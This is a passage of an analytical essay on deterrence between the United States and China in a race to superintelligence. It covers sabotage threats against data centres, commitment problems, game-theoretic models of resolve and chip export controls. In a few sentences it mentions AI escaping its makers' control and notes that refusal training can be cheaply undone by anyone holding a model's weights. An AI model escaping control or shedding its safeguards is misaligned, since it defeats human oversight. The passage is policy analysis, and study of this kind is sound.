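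The trailing power could lose the security of its nuclear arsenal, which can be safe today and vulnerable in five years. An online essay, *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, considers what might have happened if the United States had acquired fully developed intercontinental missiles in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers and had no nuclear submarines. The United States would have been tempted to strike before Soviet forces became more varied, and the Soviet Union would have been tempted to attack first. In reality, weapons improved slowly enough for each side to protect its forces against the other's next advance. If AI took over military research, the leader might gain decades of progress before its rival could respond. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* also warns that states with weaker AI would struggle to build countermeasures quickly.

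This reply is strongest against countermeasures that need new technology, such as quieter submarines, but many of the countermeasures Fearon lists don't need any. A trailing power can disconnect computers, build decoys and hide bombs with what it already has, and it can start years before the leader's new weapons appear. Goldstein and Salib mention letting more officers order a launch, and "dead hand" systems that fire automatically unless someone regularly tells them not to. These options are also available, but both make an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely.

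The trailing power can therefore probably keep some ability to retaliate, though this would reduce safety. Unless the leader could remove that ability, stopping its rival's recovery by force would be very risky. This makes the second premise weaker than the first. The trailing power could also protect its arsenal instead of resorting to sabotage. This would leave it better off if it gave way, so it would have less at stake.

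### The commitment problem

A leader with a decisive advantage might choose not to use it against its rival. The United States did not try to conquer the world during its four-year nuclear monopoly after the Second World War, though the bomb gave it far less power than a superintelligence would. Winter-Levy and Lalwani attribute this restraint to ethical, political and normative constraints. Subduing a great power could also require large sacrifices. Delaney distinguishes a decisive advantage, which makes a state almost certain to get what it wants, from an overwhelming one, which lets it do so with almost no sacrifice. A leader with only a decisive advantage might prefer trade to a damaging confrontation, especially if some of its rival's missiles still worked.

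The trailing power's government has reasons to expect worse. Delaney notes that the United States has sometimes pursued regime change against governments it thought were challenging its core interests. Even a government that trusts the present leader has to consider how that leader, or a successor, would behave once nobody could resist.

This is a commitment problem. Suppose Ben tells Anna that if she lets him register the disputed strip in his own name, she can drive over it for as long as she likes. He may mean it, but once the strip is his, Anna can't hold him to the promise, and he may change his mind or sell the house to someone who never made it. So she may sue now, at great cost to them both, even though they would both prefer a deal that Ben could not break. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Powell showed that an expected shift in power can lead states to fight for the same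 reason, even when neither is mistaken about the other's strength or aims.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States could convince other countries of its restraint. By restraint they mean a decision not to threaten another country's survival, even with AI that would make it easy to do so. They present this as being in the United States' own interest, since a preventive war could be disastrous even for the winner. What they call the power shift problem is that a penalty that matters to the leader today may seem trivial once AI has made it far richer and stronger. The type shift problem is that a leader that is peaceful today may become aggressive when new officials take office, or when dominance comes within reach.

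The model has three stages. First, the leader, which knows whether it is restrained or aggressive, gives up m to send a signal. The trailing power, which does not know the leader's type, then decides whether to start a preventive conflict, in which each side loses c. If it does not, the leader gains its decisive advantage and decides whether to exploit it. If the leader does, the trailing power loses V_B, which is larger than c, while the leader gains V_D if it is aggressive and nothing if it is restrained.

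The leader could try "tying its hands" by making a promise that carries a penalty of m if broken. This reassures the trailing power if m is at least as large as V_D, because even an aggressive leader would then be worse off breaking its word. The promise does not reveal whether the leader is aggressive or restrained. No signal can do so in the basic version of the model, because an aggressive leader would always imitate a restrained one to avert an attack.

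Spending money in advance gives the leader no reason to keep its promise, because the money is gone whatever it does later. The spending also doesn't show that the leader is restrained. An aggressive leader gains more from averting an attack, because it expects to profit from its dominance afterwards, so it will spend at least as much. Ongoing costs that the leader must pay whatever it does have the same defect. A deposit that the leader recovers only by keeping its promise can work, but it must be worth at least V_D.

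A reputation for keeping promises is unlikely to be worth that much. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if doing so seemed to benefit the country. Other governments usually punish a broken promise in later dealings, but a state with a decisive advantage may not need those dealings.

The type shift problem adds another condition. Suppose the trailing power believes the leader is restrained now but has a chance p of becoming aggressive before it gains its advantage. Holding back has an expected cost of pV_B and conflict costs c, so the trailing power will hold back only if

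p ≤ c / V_B

If the trailing power would lose 80 from subordination (V_B), as in the worked example, and expects to lose 30 from a sabotage campaign (c), mainly because it might lead to nuclear war, the largest p it will tolerate is 37.5 per cent. The model assumes that c is smaller than V_B. If any sabotage were certain to cause a nuclear war in which the trailing power lost 100, it would hold back whatever the leader's intentions.

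This calculation assumes that the leader is certain to obtain a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest find that restraint is very hard to make credible in that case, but think it much easier if the trailing power doubts that such an advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get it, or that Washington would want to use it to destroy other governments. If the trailing power sees a 60 per cent chance that the advantage is possible and a 70 per cent chance that the leader would then reach it, it puts the leader's overall chance at 42 per cent. With the same costs, it now holds back unless p is above 89 per cent. If it also expects to catch up eventually, the leader's promises need to last only until then.

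The same doubts lower the trailing power's resolve and so weaken its threats. It therefore has a reason to publicly dismiss the leader's assurances even if it believes them.

### What a strategy of restraint would involve

Some of the measures that Patell and Guest propose need no new technology. Diplomats could repeat assurances regularly, which would at least provide fresh evidence that American aims had not changed. Private assurances are easy to give, however, so they are weak evidence. The president could appoint officials with a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty. AI companies could write respect for sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that define how they intend their AI to behave.

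Congress could also make a surprise attack harder to order. Presidents have argued that they did not need its approval for air strikes on Libya in 2011, Syria in 2018 and Iran in 2025. One reform proposed in 2014 defined a significant conflict as a combat operation that involves members of the armed forces and lasts more than a week. That definition could miss an attack by autonomous weapons, which might involve no soldiers and end within a day. Legal exceptions also allow a president to keep most of Congress uninformed about covert operations indefinitely, and Patell and Guest suggest tightening them. They warn that new rules for AI-derived weapons might backfire by leading a rival to think such weapons were close.

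A stronger approach would make an attack impossible rather than unattractive, for example by building AI that refuses to help with one. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee and list several obstacles. Developers don't yet know how to make AI refuse reliably, and anyone with access to a model's weights can cheaply undo its training. The trailing power would have to verify that the leader had no secret data centre running an unrestricted model. Even an AI that refused to design weapons might make scientific discoveries that engineers could turn into weapons, or help build a successor that would design them.

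Three more speculative options would put something valuable at risk or restrict the weapons themselves. Under an escrow arrangement, the United States could keep many AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them. A very powerful United States might retake the chips by force, but it would have to strike both the host and its own rival at once. Nobody knows how large the deposit would need to be, since a loss that would be painful today might be negligible to an economy transformed by superintelligence.

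"Active shields" are weapons that can fire only after an enemy attack. They would have to make up most of the arsenal, and neither side must be able to make them register a false attack or miss a real one. A simpler option is to restrict where weapons work, for example by having a missile disable itself on entering the rival's airspace. The last option is automatic degradation, in which sensors that detected an American first strike would cut the power to American military data centres. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran worked similarly, in that United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. A more severe automatic penalty would make a false alarm more damaging.

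Patell and Guest admit that Washington is very unlikely to accept such limits on its sovereignty today. The measures most likely to convince a frightened rival depend on technology and political support that do not exist. The available measures are weaker but might be enough for a rival that already doubts the leader will achieve dominance. Mazarr also recommends formal promises by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI projects, but concedes that there is too little trust for promises alone to suffice.

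Another proposal from RAND relies less on promises. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) advise the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways of countering an adversary's AI-enabled forces, without trying to win the race or slow it. A trailing power could adopt the same policy. If it could withstand the leader's new weapons, it would lose less by remaining behind and would not have to trust anyone's intentions.

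### Recognising the danger in time

The fourth premise is partly in tension with the first. Faster acceleration in AI research may give the leader a larger advantage, but it also gives the trailing power less time to notice. Delaney thinks an acceleration that took months or years might be fast enough to give the leader a decisive advantage and slow enough for China to respond. A sudden breakthrough in algorithms could take China by surprise, and a slow advance might never give the leader a decisive advantage.

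Spying would help the trailing power track the leader's progress. Delaney expects China to follow American AI projects closely, and doubts that American companies can keep their technical progress secret. But intelligence officers could correctly report all of a model's test scores and still fail to foresee a new weapon that its owner could build with it. CNAS adds that the arrival of AGI may be neither distinct nor observable, in which case a government waiting for a clear signal would never get one. The leader could also expand its data centres gradually, so that no single month's growth seemed to justify a war.

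Karl Mueller, another contributor to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, argues that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about the technology, whether or not they are right. A government might attack because it wrongly thought its rival was about to disarm it. Miles Brundage, in the same volume, warns that a state in this position may feel an "imperative to strike first". So the trailing power may have high resolve even if the first three premises are false, or very little if they are true but its leaders think the idea is science fiction.

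Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, in a reply to critics published by AI Frontiers, repeat that no superpower would passively let a rival gain an insurmountable advantage. That assumes the superpower can see it happening. The leader's own arguments for racing could convince the trailing power that it is. A president who asks Congress for money on the grounds that AI will bring lasting dominance also gives the trailing power a reason for sabotage. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, point out that the case for an American race to superintelligence assumes both that it would bring a decisive military advantage and that states put their survival first. A rival that accepted these assumptions would have good reason to fight before the race was over.

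### Losing rank, freedom of action or the regime

Permanent subordination could mean that a state loses its rank, its freedom to act abroad, or its government, and these losses would not justify equal risks. Delaney counts China as disempowered if the Communist Party has lost power or if the country is no longer a great power, but to the party's leaders those outcomes would be very different.

Losing rank means having a smaller economy, less advanced technology and less prestige than the leader. A trailing power has already experienced much of this. It may deeply resent its position, but it can still govern itself and trade, and its people may even become richer if the leader's inventions spread. The loss is small compared with a nuclear war, so it produces little resolve in the brinkmanship model. It might justify spying and theft, and perhaps hacking that the leader would struggle to trace,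 but a threat to fire missiles at data centres merely to avoid second place would be hard to believe.

The trailing power's larger loss would be its freedom of action abroad. Goldstein and Salib argue that if the United States lost the AI race but kept its nuclear arsenal, it could still deter an invasion of its own territory but could no longer police the globe. It could not credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea, and China could fight proxy wars with little fear of defeat. If China lost instead, it might have to give up its hopes of controlling Taiwan, and its partners might fall under American influence.

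How much risk such a loss would justify depends on the issue. Fearon, like Powell, treats nuclear crises as auctions in risk, and he thinks the balance of interests matters in them at least as much as the balance of conventional forces. China's leaders regard Taiwan as vital, so the prospect of losing it for good might justify a considerable risk. Losing influence over a distant ally would justify much less. In either case, the trailing power could wait until the particular dispute arises and resist then. It doesn't have to attack the leader's AI unless it expects that waiting would leave it unable to resist.

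The fall of the regime is the outcome most likely to justify a serious risk of war, because the people who decide whether to fight would lose their power and possibly their lives. Nuclear weapons are also better at preventing this outcome than any other. Fearon points out that North Korea has 7 per cent of America's population and a tiny economy by comparison, yet its arsenal makes it fairly safe from invasion. If China's arsenal survives, the Communist Party should be at least as safe from an American invasion.

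The trailing power may be less safe from subversion. A leader with superintelligence could spread persuasive propaganda, expose officials' secrets or help dissidents organise. A government cannot easily threaten nuclear retaliation for a protest movement whose origin it can't prove. Fearon considers it fanciful that AI could make a large majority of people believe whatever its owner wanted, and expects more distrust and division instead. These could still endanger a ruling party that depends on controlling information.

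A trailing power that keeps its second-strike capability is more likely to lose rank and freedom of action than to lose its government. Its threat to risk war becomes much more believable if it thinks AI is about to make its nuclear arsenal useless, since it would then be choosing between a crisis in which it can still retaliate and a later one in which it cannot. But that fear would also give it an urgent reason to protect the arsenal, and doing so is usually safer than attacking the leader's data centres.

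## What the leading power stands to lose

A leading power whose rival threatens sabotage can respond by threatening to keep developing its AI regardless, to retaliate if attacked, or to strike first if the rival is about to overtake it. It could mean one of these threats and be bluffing about another, because each protects something different.

Continuing to develop AI protects the leader's chance of a decisive advantage. How much it would lose by stopping depends on what its rival does in the meantime. Retaliating protects its territory and people from further attacks, which it would want to do even if it had little use for superintelligence. Striking first would protect it from permanent subordination, which the trailing power already fears. A threat to strike first is weak while the United States is months ahead, because China is not yet about to overtake it.

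### The case that the leader has less at stake

Delaney argues that the American public cares little about gaining a decisive advantage and would care far more about avoiding a nuclear war if one seemed likely. At the critical moment, the government would probably still be accountable enough to the public to prefer a settlement. An outcome in which both countries survive as major powers would meet most American aims, so Washington would gain a lot from negotiating.

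In the worked example, the leader valued winning at 60, which assumes that it values dominance for its own sake. The argument for racing that Katzke and Futerman examine does not need that assumption, because a leader that puts its survival first races only to prevent anyone else from winning. If such a leader valued winning at 10, its resolve against a demand that both sides stop would be 20/110, or 0.18, instead of 0.44. Offensive realists, who think great powers want as much power as they can get, would keep the higher figure.

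The leader might also lose control of the AI it builds. Katzke and Futerman point out that an AI able to overpower a rival's armed forces would threaten its maker too. Even if the AI stayed under control, it could give a few people enough power to end the leading state's democracy. If the leader sees a one in five chance of losing control and considers that outcome as bad as nuclear war, its payoff from winning falls from 60 to 28 and its resolve falls from 0.44 to 0.30. This assumes that stopping would remove the danger.

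It is less clear how much the leader would have to give up. Writing in December 2024, Katzke and Futerman distinguished a race to superintelligence from a general lead in technology, which was what most American politicians wanted at the time. They expected a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. That is less plausible now that AI systems do a growing share of AI research, because halting that research would probably also slow work on commercial products.

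Domestic politics could also make giving way more painful. Delaney warns that submitting to threats might look weak and that hawks might prevail even if a settlement were in the country's interest. A president could limit the political damage by presenting the halt as a response to America's own safety worries.

### If the leader stops alone

Many Americans who oppose a halt think the danger would remain because China would carry on. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that democracies can slow down only as much as their companies' lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party allows. His reasons, quoted in Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026), are that the Chinese projects would run risks that American companies are trying to prevent, and that if they succeeded anyway, China could dominate democracies militarily, for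 example with AI-driven drones. Michael Kuiken, a member of a commission that advises Congress on China, told Axios (2025) that it was critical for the United States to be the first mover on AGI.

By Amodei's reasoning, how much the leader stands to lose depends on how long a pause its rival demands. If the lead is three months, as Raschka's comparison of public models suggests, the leader loses little from a two-month pause but could lose a great deal from a year-long one.

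Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei leaves out most of the steps between a Chinese lead and Chinese domination. Bauschard also finds it odd that Amodei warns of AI escaping human control, then assumes it would obey the Chinese state.

These doubts resemble the ones about whether China would be subordinate if it fell behind. An American official who dismisses China's fears as science fiction cannot consistently cite the same fears as a reason never to pause. If a lead in AI adds little to a country's power, both sides have less at stake, and the balance of resolve between them may hardly change.

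*Red Lines* (Remler, 2026) argues that Chinese AI threatens American security whoever is ahead. At least seven Chinese developers make highly capable systems, and some of these can already contribute to cyberattacks. A system that could run a hacking campaign by itself would be dangerous even if an American one were better. This argument makes it look riskier for the United States to stop alone, because Chinese systems would keep improving. But it also makes the lead look less valuable, since being ahead doesn't remove the danger, and it gives the United States a reason to want a halt that binds China too.

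### Racing despite a shared danger

Since a superintelligence that escaped control could harm everyone, a large enough danger might be expected to restrain both sides. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, uses a model to argue that it would not. Two states are each deciding whether to deploy AGI first. The first to do so pays a cost I. With probability π the AI is safe and produces a prize worth V, of which the other state gets a share S. Otherwise there is a catastrophe and each state loses D. The expected payoffs are:

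First to deploy: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

The other state: SπV − (1 − π)D

Each state would rather deploy first if the upper payoff is larger. The catastrophe term, (1 − π)D, is the same in both, so it cancels out, leaving

(1 − 2S)πV > I

The size of the catastrophe has no effect on the decision. Suppose the winner gets a prize worth 100 and the other side gets nothing, each side loses 200 in a catastrophe whoever deploys, the first to deploy loses 10 by deploying, and the AI has an even chance of being safe. The first to deploy expects −60 and the other state −100, so each wants to be first, although both would get 0 if neither deployed. If the catastrophe were twice as bad, they would expect −160 and −200, and going first would still be better by 40.

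Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which states deploy AI despite expecting a loss. The region grows as the catastrophe gets worse, because the expected value of deploying falls while deploying remains just as attractive relative to coming second.

The race results from the assumption that the winner takes nearly everything. Tan sets the loser's share of the prize, S, close to zero, arguing that the first state with AGI would dominate the other in every field. In Tan's example, neither state would want to deploy first if the loser received more than 40 per cent of the prize, so Tan proposes sharing it as one remedy.

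The danger also cancels out because a state that waits is sure to see its rival deploy equally risky AI. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a state that holds its fire can expect to survive, so a more destructive war is a stronger deterrent. Abraham, Kavner and Moon, whose 2025 model Tan discusses, found that mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first. In their model, the states choose before the race begins whether to cooperate. Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that neither state can count on the other to stop.

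The pressure to race is stronger if the leader trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. Suppose it thinks its own AI has a 50 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's has a 40 per cent chance. Waiting is now worth −120, so deploying first is better by 60. If the catastrophe were twice as bad, that advantage would rise to 80. A leader that shares Amodei's view of Chinese projects could therefore become more eager to race as it became more worried about an AI catastrophe.

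Tan's model leaves out sabotage, which could prevent the cancellation because the saboteur chooses whom to hurt. In the original example, the leader would prefer to wait if it expected to lose more than an additional 40 to sabotage by deploying. So a threat to sabotage whoever deploys first may restrain a leader even when a danger shared by everyone would not.

### A demand that both sides stop

In the worked example, if the trailing power demands that the leader stop alone and plans to use the pause to take the lead, its resolve is 0.88. The leader's resolve is 0.81 if it expects to be overtaken. If the trailing power offers to stop as well, its payoff from winning falls from 60 to 0, but its resolve falls only to 0.80, because most of what it has at stake is avoiding subordination. The leader's resolve drops to 0.44 because it no longer expects to be overtaken. The offer therefore widens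 the trailing power's advantage in resolve from 0.07 to 0.36.

Delaney thinks the United States would probably escalate if China sabotaged American AI while racing ahead with its own. But a China worried enough to attack would probably also accept limits on its own AI in return for an American slowdown, which would make a settlement easier.

Katzke and Futerman describe the race as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers mutual restraint and races only if it expects the other to race. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would race even if it were certain that the other would stop. If they are right, the leader would resist a mutual halt largely because it feared that the trailing power would cheat. In the worked example, a 50% chance that the trailing power would secretly continue and overtake the leader raises the leader's resolve from 0.44 to 0.63.

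Under a mutual halt, the United States would also keep far more computing power than China and could use it if the agreement collapsed. This makes a halt easier for Washington to accept but harder for Beijing to offer.

### How an attack would change the leader's stakes

If a missile destroys a data centre on the leader's territory, the leader's decision changes from how much risk to run for an edge in AI to whether to let a foreign power bomb the country without reply. The United States faced the second decision after Pearl Harbor.

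Suppose nuclear war is still −100 for the leader, and retaliation that ended the attacks would leave it at −10 because of the damage already done. If the trailing power has only hacked a data centre, not retaliating might leave the leader at −15. Its resolve to retaliate is then 5/90, or about 0.06. If a missile has killed people, not retaliating might leave the leader at −60, since other targets could be next and allies would doubt American protection. Its resolve is then 50/90, or about 0.56.

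Neither calculation includes the future value of superintelligence. A trailing power could correctly judge that the leader cares little about its AI lead and still badly underestimate how strongly the leader would respond to a missile strike.

Delaney's version of the MAIM ladder includes hiring American criminals to cut fibre-optic cables, assassinating AI researchers, and detonating nuclear weapons high above the United States to destroy electronics. Because AI infrastructure is closely tied to economic and military power, an attack on it may look more aggressive than its planners intended.

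Where data centres are built also affects the leader's stakes. For those who prefer an AI slowdown enforced by sabotage threats over an American race, Delaney suggests building data centres in remote places, away from military and civilian infrastructure, so that an attack would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a war. For those who prefer the race, Delaney suggests hardening data centres and having the United States credibly commit to severe retaliation.

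The leader's threat to retaliate is therefore much easier to believe against missiles than against hacking. Jacob Stokes, who wrote the CNAS report on AGI, considered what the United States might do as the "laggard state". He wrote that cyberattacks to sabotage AGI "might not provoke large-scale retaliation", according to *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins 2026). Katzke and Futerman write that a rival might think it could keep the war limited even after a conventional attack. The estimate of 0.56 suggests that this would be dangerous to assume.

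Retaliating for a strike would not restart the AI project. The leading power might destroy the bases that launched the missiles and then agree to a mutual halt because it had decided that superintelligence was not worth another attack. Its readiness to retaliate is therefore only weak evidence that it would keep developing AI under threat.

### Delaney's estimate

Delaney combined judgments about both sides into one estimate of whether sabotage threats would work:

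| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| China expects to be almost totally disempowered if the United States alone develops superintelligence | 70% |
| If so, China attacks American AI projects and delays them by at least six months | 60% |
| If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |
| All three | about 25% |

Delaney expects Chinese awareness to grow as AI advances, but thinks China's establishment may find talk of a decisive advantage too speculative. The strategic case for sabotage seems strong to Delaney, though governments may find it psychologically and institutionally hard to start. Sabotage would seem less outlandish if China and the United States were already fighting over Taiwan. Delaney thinks that China could do substantial damage without using nuclear weapons and that Washington would very much want to avoid a major war. But Washington might think Beijing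 was bluffing, since many of China's past "final warnings" had little consequence.

By these figures, the chance that AI development slows by at least six months is 70 per cent of 60 per cent, or 42 per cent, because the second step already includes a delay of that length. Delaney gives the chance of this delay as 25 per cent, but that is the chance that the United States also backs down. Neither figure covers the case in which the threat works without an attack. Delaney notes that if Washington expected China to attack and expected to give way itself, its best strategy might be not to race, at least not visibly.

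Delaney calls the three steps "largely independent", but also says that China may be less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate. The probabilities can still be multiplied if each one takes the earlier steps into account. But the last one is hard to estimate, because it applies only to cases where China has chosen to attack, and China would make that choice partly by guessing how Washington would respond.

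Suppose the American government has a 60 per cent chance of backing down, and China can usually tell whether it would. China attacks 90 per cent of the time if Washington would back down and 15 per cent of the time if Washington would not. China still attacks 60 per cent of the time overall, but Washington now backs down after 90 per cent of the attacks. The chance that all three steps happen rises from 25 to 38 per cent.

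An attack could also make the American government more determined. If that cut the chance of its backing down from 60 to 40 per cent, the chance of all three steps would fall to 17 per cent. An attack is more likely to strengthen the government's resolve if the six-month delay requires missiles than if hackers can cause it without killing anyone.

### Preparing to strike first

In August 2026, CNAS recommended that the United States hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration, wanted the government to consider diplomacy, espionage, cyberattacks and military strikes on Chinese data centres, including strikes before China had AGI. At an online event, Stokes said that the Pentagon and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence they would need to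 justify such action.

Stokes asked the government to study military strikes and, according to the French article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, called them the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war. Some coverage put the strikes in the headline, though, such as The Star's *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026).

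William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, warned that strikes on Chinese data centres could start a war between two nuclear powers. He called attacking the centres because of how China might one day use them "the height of recklessness", and 观察者网 repeated the phrase in the headline of *鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026).

CNAS itself doubts whether AGI would bring dominance, which weakens the case for striking because it implies that the United States could survive coming second. The United States could also reduce its loss by stealing China's AGI, though Stokes notes that for decades American intelligence agencies have not been organised to steal technological secrets.

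Holding an exercise would cost little, so it would not prove that Washington was willing to fight. RAND already runs similar simulations. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants respond to an AGI crisis with the help of a simulated national security adviser. An exercise on strikes could still make an attack easier to carry out by identifying targets and weapons.

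### Restricting remote access to chips

The United States has also tried to keep its edge by limiting China's access to computing power. Export controls restrict which chips Chinese companies can buy, but they could still use advanced American chips remotely, in data centres in other countries. In November 2026, the Commerce Department bureau that administers the controls announced a rule to close this gap (BIS, 2026).

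The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Suppliers anywhere in the world now need a licence to provide advanced chips if they know a data centre will use them to supply significant computing power to companies based in China or their foreign subsidiaries. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for many chip shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might divert the chips.

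The rule restricting chips is evidence that Washington values its lead, but it is weak evidence of how much risk of war Washington would accept to keep it, because restricting chips is far less dangerous than bombing a data centre.

If the chip rule lengthens the American lead, the United States has more time to pause without being overtaken, so it loses less by giving way to a demand for a temporary halt. But Bauschard argues that an overwhelming lead could make China think its chance to act was running out, and cites a 2025 warning by the research group FP Analytics that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI if it thought AGI was near. If the rule persuaded Chinese leaders that they could no longer catch up, it would raise their resolve, from 0.36 to 0.82 in the worked example, and make their threats of sabotage more believable.

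## Which side is defending the status quo

Washington sees the new chip rule as defensive because it protects a lead the United States already has, while Beijing sees it as aggressive because it takes away computing power that Chinese companies could already rent. This affects resolve because deterrence theorists expect a state to take more risks to keep something than to gain it. The American political scientists Robert Jervis, Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing thought this usually gives the defender of the status quo an advantage in a crisis.

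### Where the defender's advantage comes from

The status quo can affect resolve only by changing a side's payoffs. Suppose two states claim an island worth 20 to each, and a war would leave each 100 worse off than today. Relative to today, the state that holds the island stays at 0 if it wins, falls to −20 if it gives way and falls to −100 in a war, so its resolve is 20/100, or 0.20. The challenger rises to 20 if it wins, stays at 0 if it gives way and falls to −100 in a war, so its resolve is 20/120, or 0.17.

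The holder's advantage grows if retreating would change what other states expect of it. A state that hands over territory it has held for years may face demands for more. If that prospect adds another 10 to what it would lose by retreating, its resolve rises to 0.30. A challenger that gives up returns to its original position, and its neighbours learn only that it would not fight for the island. In *The Second-Order Impact of Relative Power on Outcomes of Crisis Bargaining*, Movsisyan (2021) adds a psychological reason, loss aversion, and argues from experiments in behavioural economics that a state expecting a loss accepts more risk than one hoping for a gain.

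A defender that cares little about the island can still lose. If the island were worth only 5 to the defender, the defender's resolve would be 0.15, below the challenger's, even including its fear of further demands.

### Why stopping a project is harder than preventing one

In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence*, Schelling coined the word "compellence" and explained that it is usually harder than deterrence because the side that wants a change has to move first. If Anna parks on the disputed strip before Ben's builders arrive, he cannot build without damaging her car, and she doesn't have to do anything more. If she comes home to a finished wall, parking beside it achieves nothing, and she has to sue or tear the wall down.

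A trailing power is in a similar position once a training run is under way, because the run will finish unless somebody interferes. Schelling noted that the other side often believes a compellent threat only after the punishment has begun. The trailing power therefore needs a measure it can bear to start and keep up until the leader gives in. A blockade is better for this than a missile strike, since it does little damage on the first day and leaves the other side to decide what happens next. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. But that would not stop a run on chips the leader had already installed.

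Timing is also difficult for the rival, because a demand to stop a training run needs a deadline, while a demand not to start one does not. If the deadline is too soon, the leader cannot comply, and if it is too late, the run will already be over. For example, if a run lasts four months and saboteurs need three to do serious damage, a rival that spends the first two months issuing warnings will have too little time left for them to do it.

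The leader could pause a training run quickly, but could also restart it. Schelling wrote that when compliance means not resuming something, the threatener needs a pledge, a hostage or the ability to apply the pressure again. A trailing power would therefore have to keep its means of sabotage working long after the leader stopped, while the leader looked for them.

Complying with a compellent threat also looks more like submission than complying with a deterrent one. A state that never starts a project can say that it never wanted to. In 1962, the Soviet Union could not claim that it had been about to remove its missiles from Cuba anyway. Schelling also gives the example of the American base at Guantánamo, where Fidel Castro turned off the water. If an earthquake had cut the supply, the United States might have left without appearing to submit. Similarly, the leading AI power could more easily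 halt a training run after an accident in its own laboratory than after a public threat.

So a threat can make the leader less willing to do what the trailing power wants. In the worked example, the leader lost 10 by stopping and its resolve was 0.44. If stopping under threat also looked like surrender and invited further demands, raising the leader's loss to 30, its resolve would be 90/160, or 0.56. The trailing power could reduce this loss by threatening in private and promising to ask for nothing else. But Schelling thought such promises were harder to prove in compellence, because the other side has to give way before it finds out whether more demands will follow.

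### Three meanings of the status quo

In an AI dispute, each government can sincerely claim to be the defender, because they may disagree about what they are defending.

The status quo may be the present distribution of power, in which each great power can protect itself against the others. A project that would end this distribution challenges the status quo even if it harms nobody while under way, so by this standard the trailing power is defending the status quo.

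The status quo may instead be the present trend, meaning what would happen if nobody interfered. The United States is ahead and is adding computing power faster than China, so its next training run continues a course that both countries have been on for years, and a demand to stop would change that course. NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, argues that China gains from slowing everyone else down while it tries to speed up. But China can also appeal to a trend. If it was catching up until Washington restricted its access to chips, then Washington was the one that changed the status quo.

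Finally, the status quo may be each state's freedom to develop technology at home. On this view, a data centre in Texas is a domestic matter, like a steel mill, and whoever interferes with it is the aggressor. The same applies to China, so the American strikes on Chinese data centres that CNAS wanted officials to consider would also be aggression.

The superpowers disagreed over which of them was defending the status quo in Cuba. President Kennedy presented the missiles as a Soviet challenge to the United States. The Soviet government in reply accused Washington of "assuming the right to demand that states should account to it" for how they organised their defences. Schelling thought this wording was meant to loosen Moscow's own commitment, because if the issue was American piracy against Cuba, the Soviet Union could protest without being obliged to fight. A leading AI power that wanted to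 avoid a war over AI could likewise describe sabotage as a crime by hackers.

Suppose the leader starts a very large training run that its rival has warned it against. The type of threat depends on which status quo one has in mind:

| Status quo | What the rival wants to stop | Threat before the run starts | Threat during the run | Defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution of power | A decisive advantage, which the leader does not yet have | Deterrence | Deterrence | Trailing power |
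| Trend | An AI programme that has been growing for years | Compellence | Compellence | Leader |
| Freedom at home | This particular run | Deterrence | Compellence | Leader |

If the status quo is freedom at home, a warning issued before the run is deterrence, but the trailing power is still the challenger because it is trying to deter the leader from exercising a right. A threat can therefore be a deterrent without being defensive. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, notes that some of the literature calls the deterred party the aggressor, which assumes an answer to the question the two governments are arguing about.

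The leader's threat to retaliate counts as deterrence in every case, as long as the rival has not yet attacked. This gives the leader a practical advantage even if it is the one challenging the status quo, because it can wait for the rival to move.

### Self-defence or aggression

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a RAND commentary on MAIM, called threats to sabotage superintelligence projects "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja replied that this confuses self-defence with aggression. They see the pursuit of total dominance as unilateral and coercive, and threats of sabotage as attempts to preserve some balance of power. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, written by the people who proposed MAIM, asks American readers to imagine how their own government might reasonably respond if Beijing were ahead.

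A threat of sabotage can be unilateral, coercive and defensive at once. Kennedy blockaded Cuba to force the Soviet Union to withdraw its missiles, and most Americans considered that self-defence. The disagreement is over whether the leader's project wrongs the trailing power before any attack has taken place.

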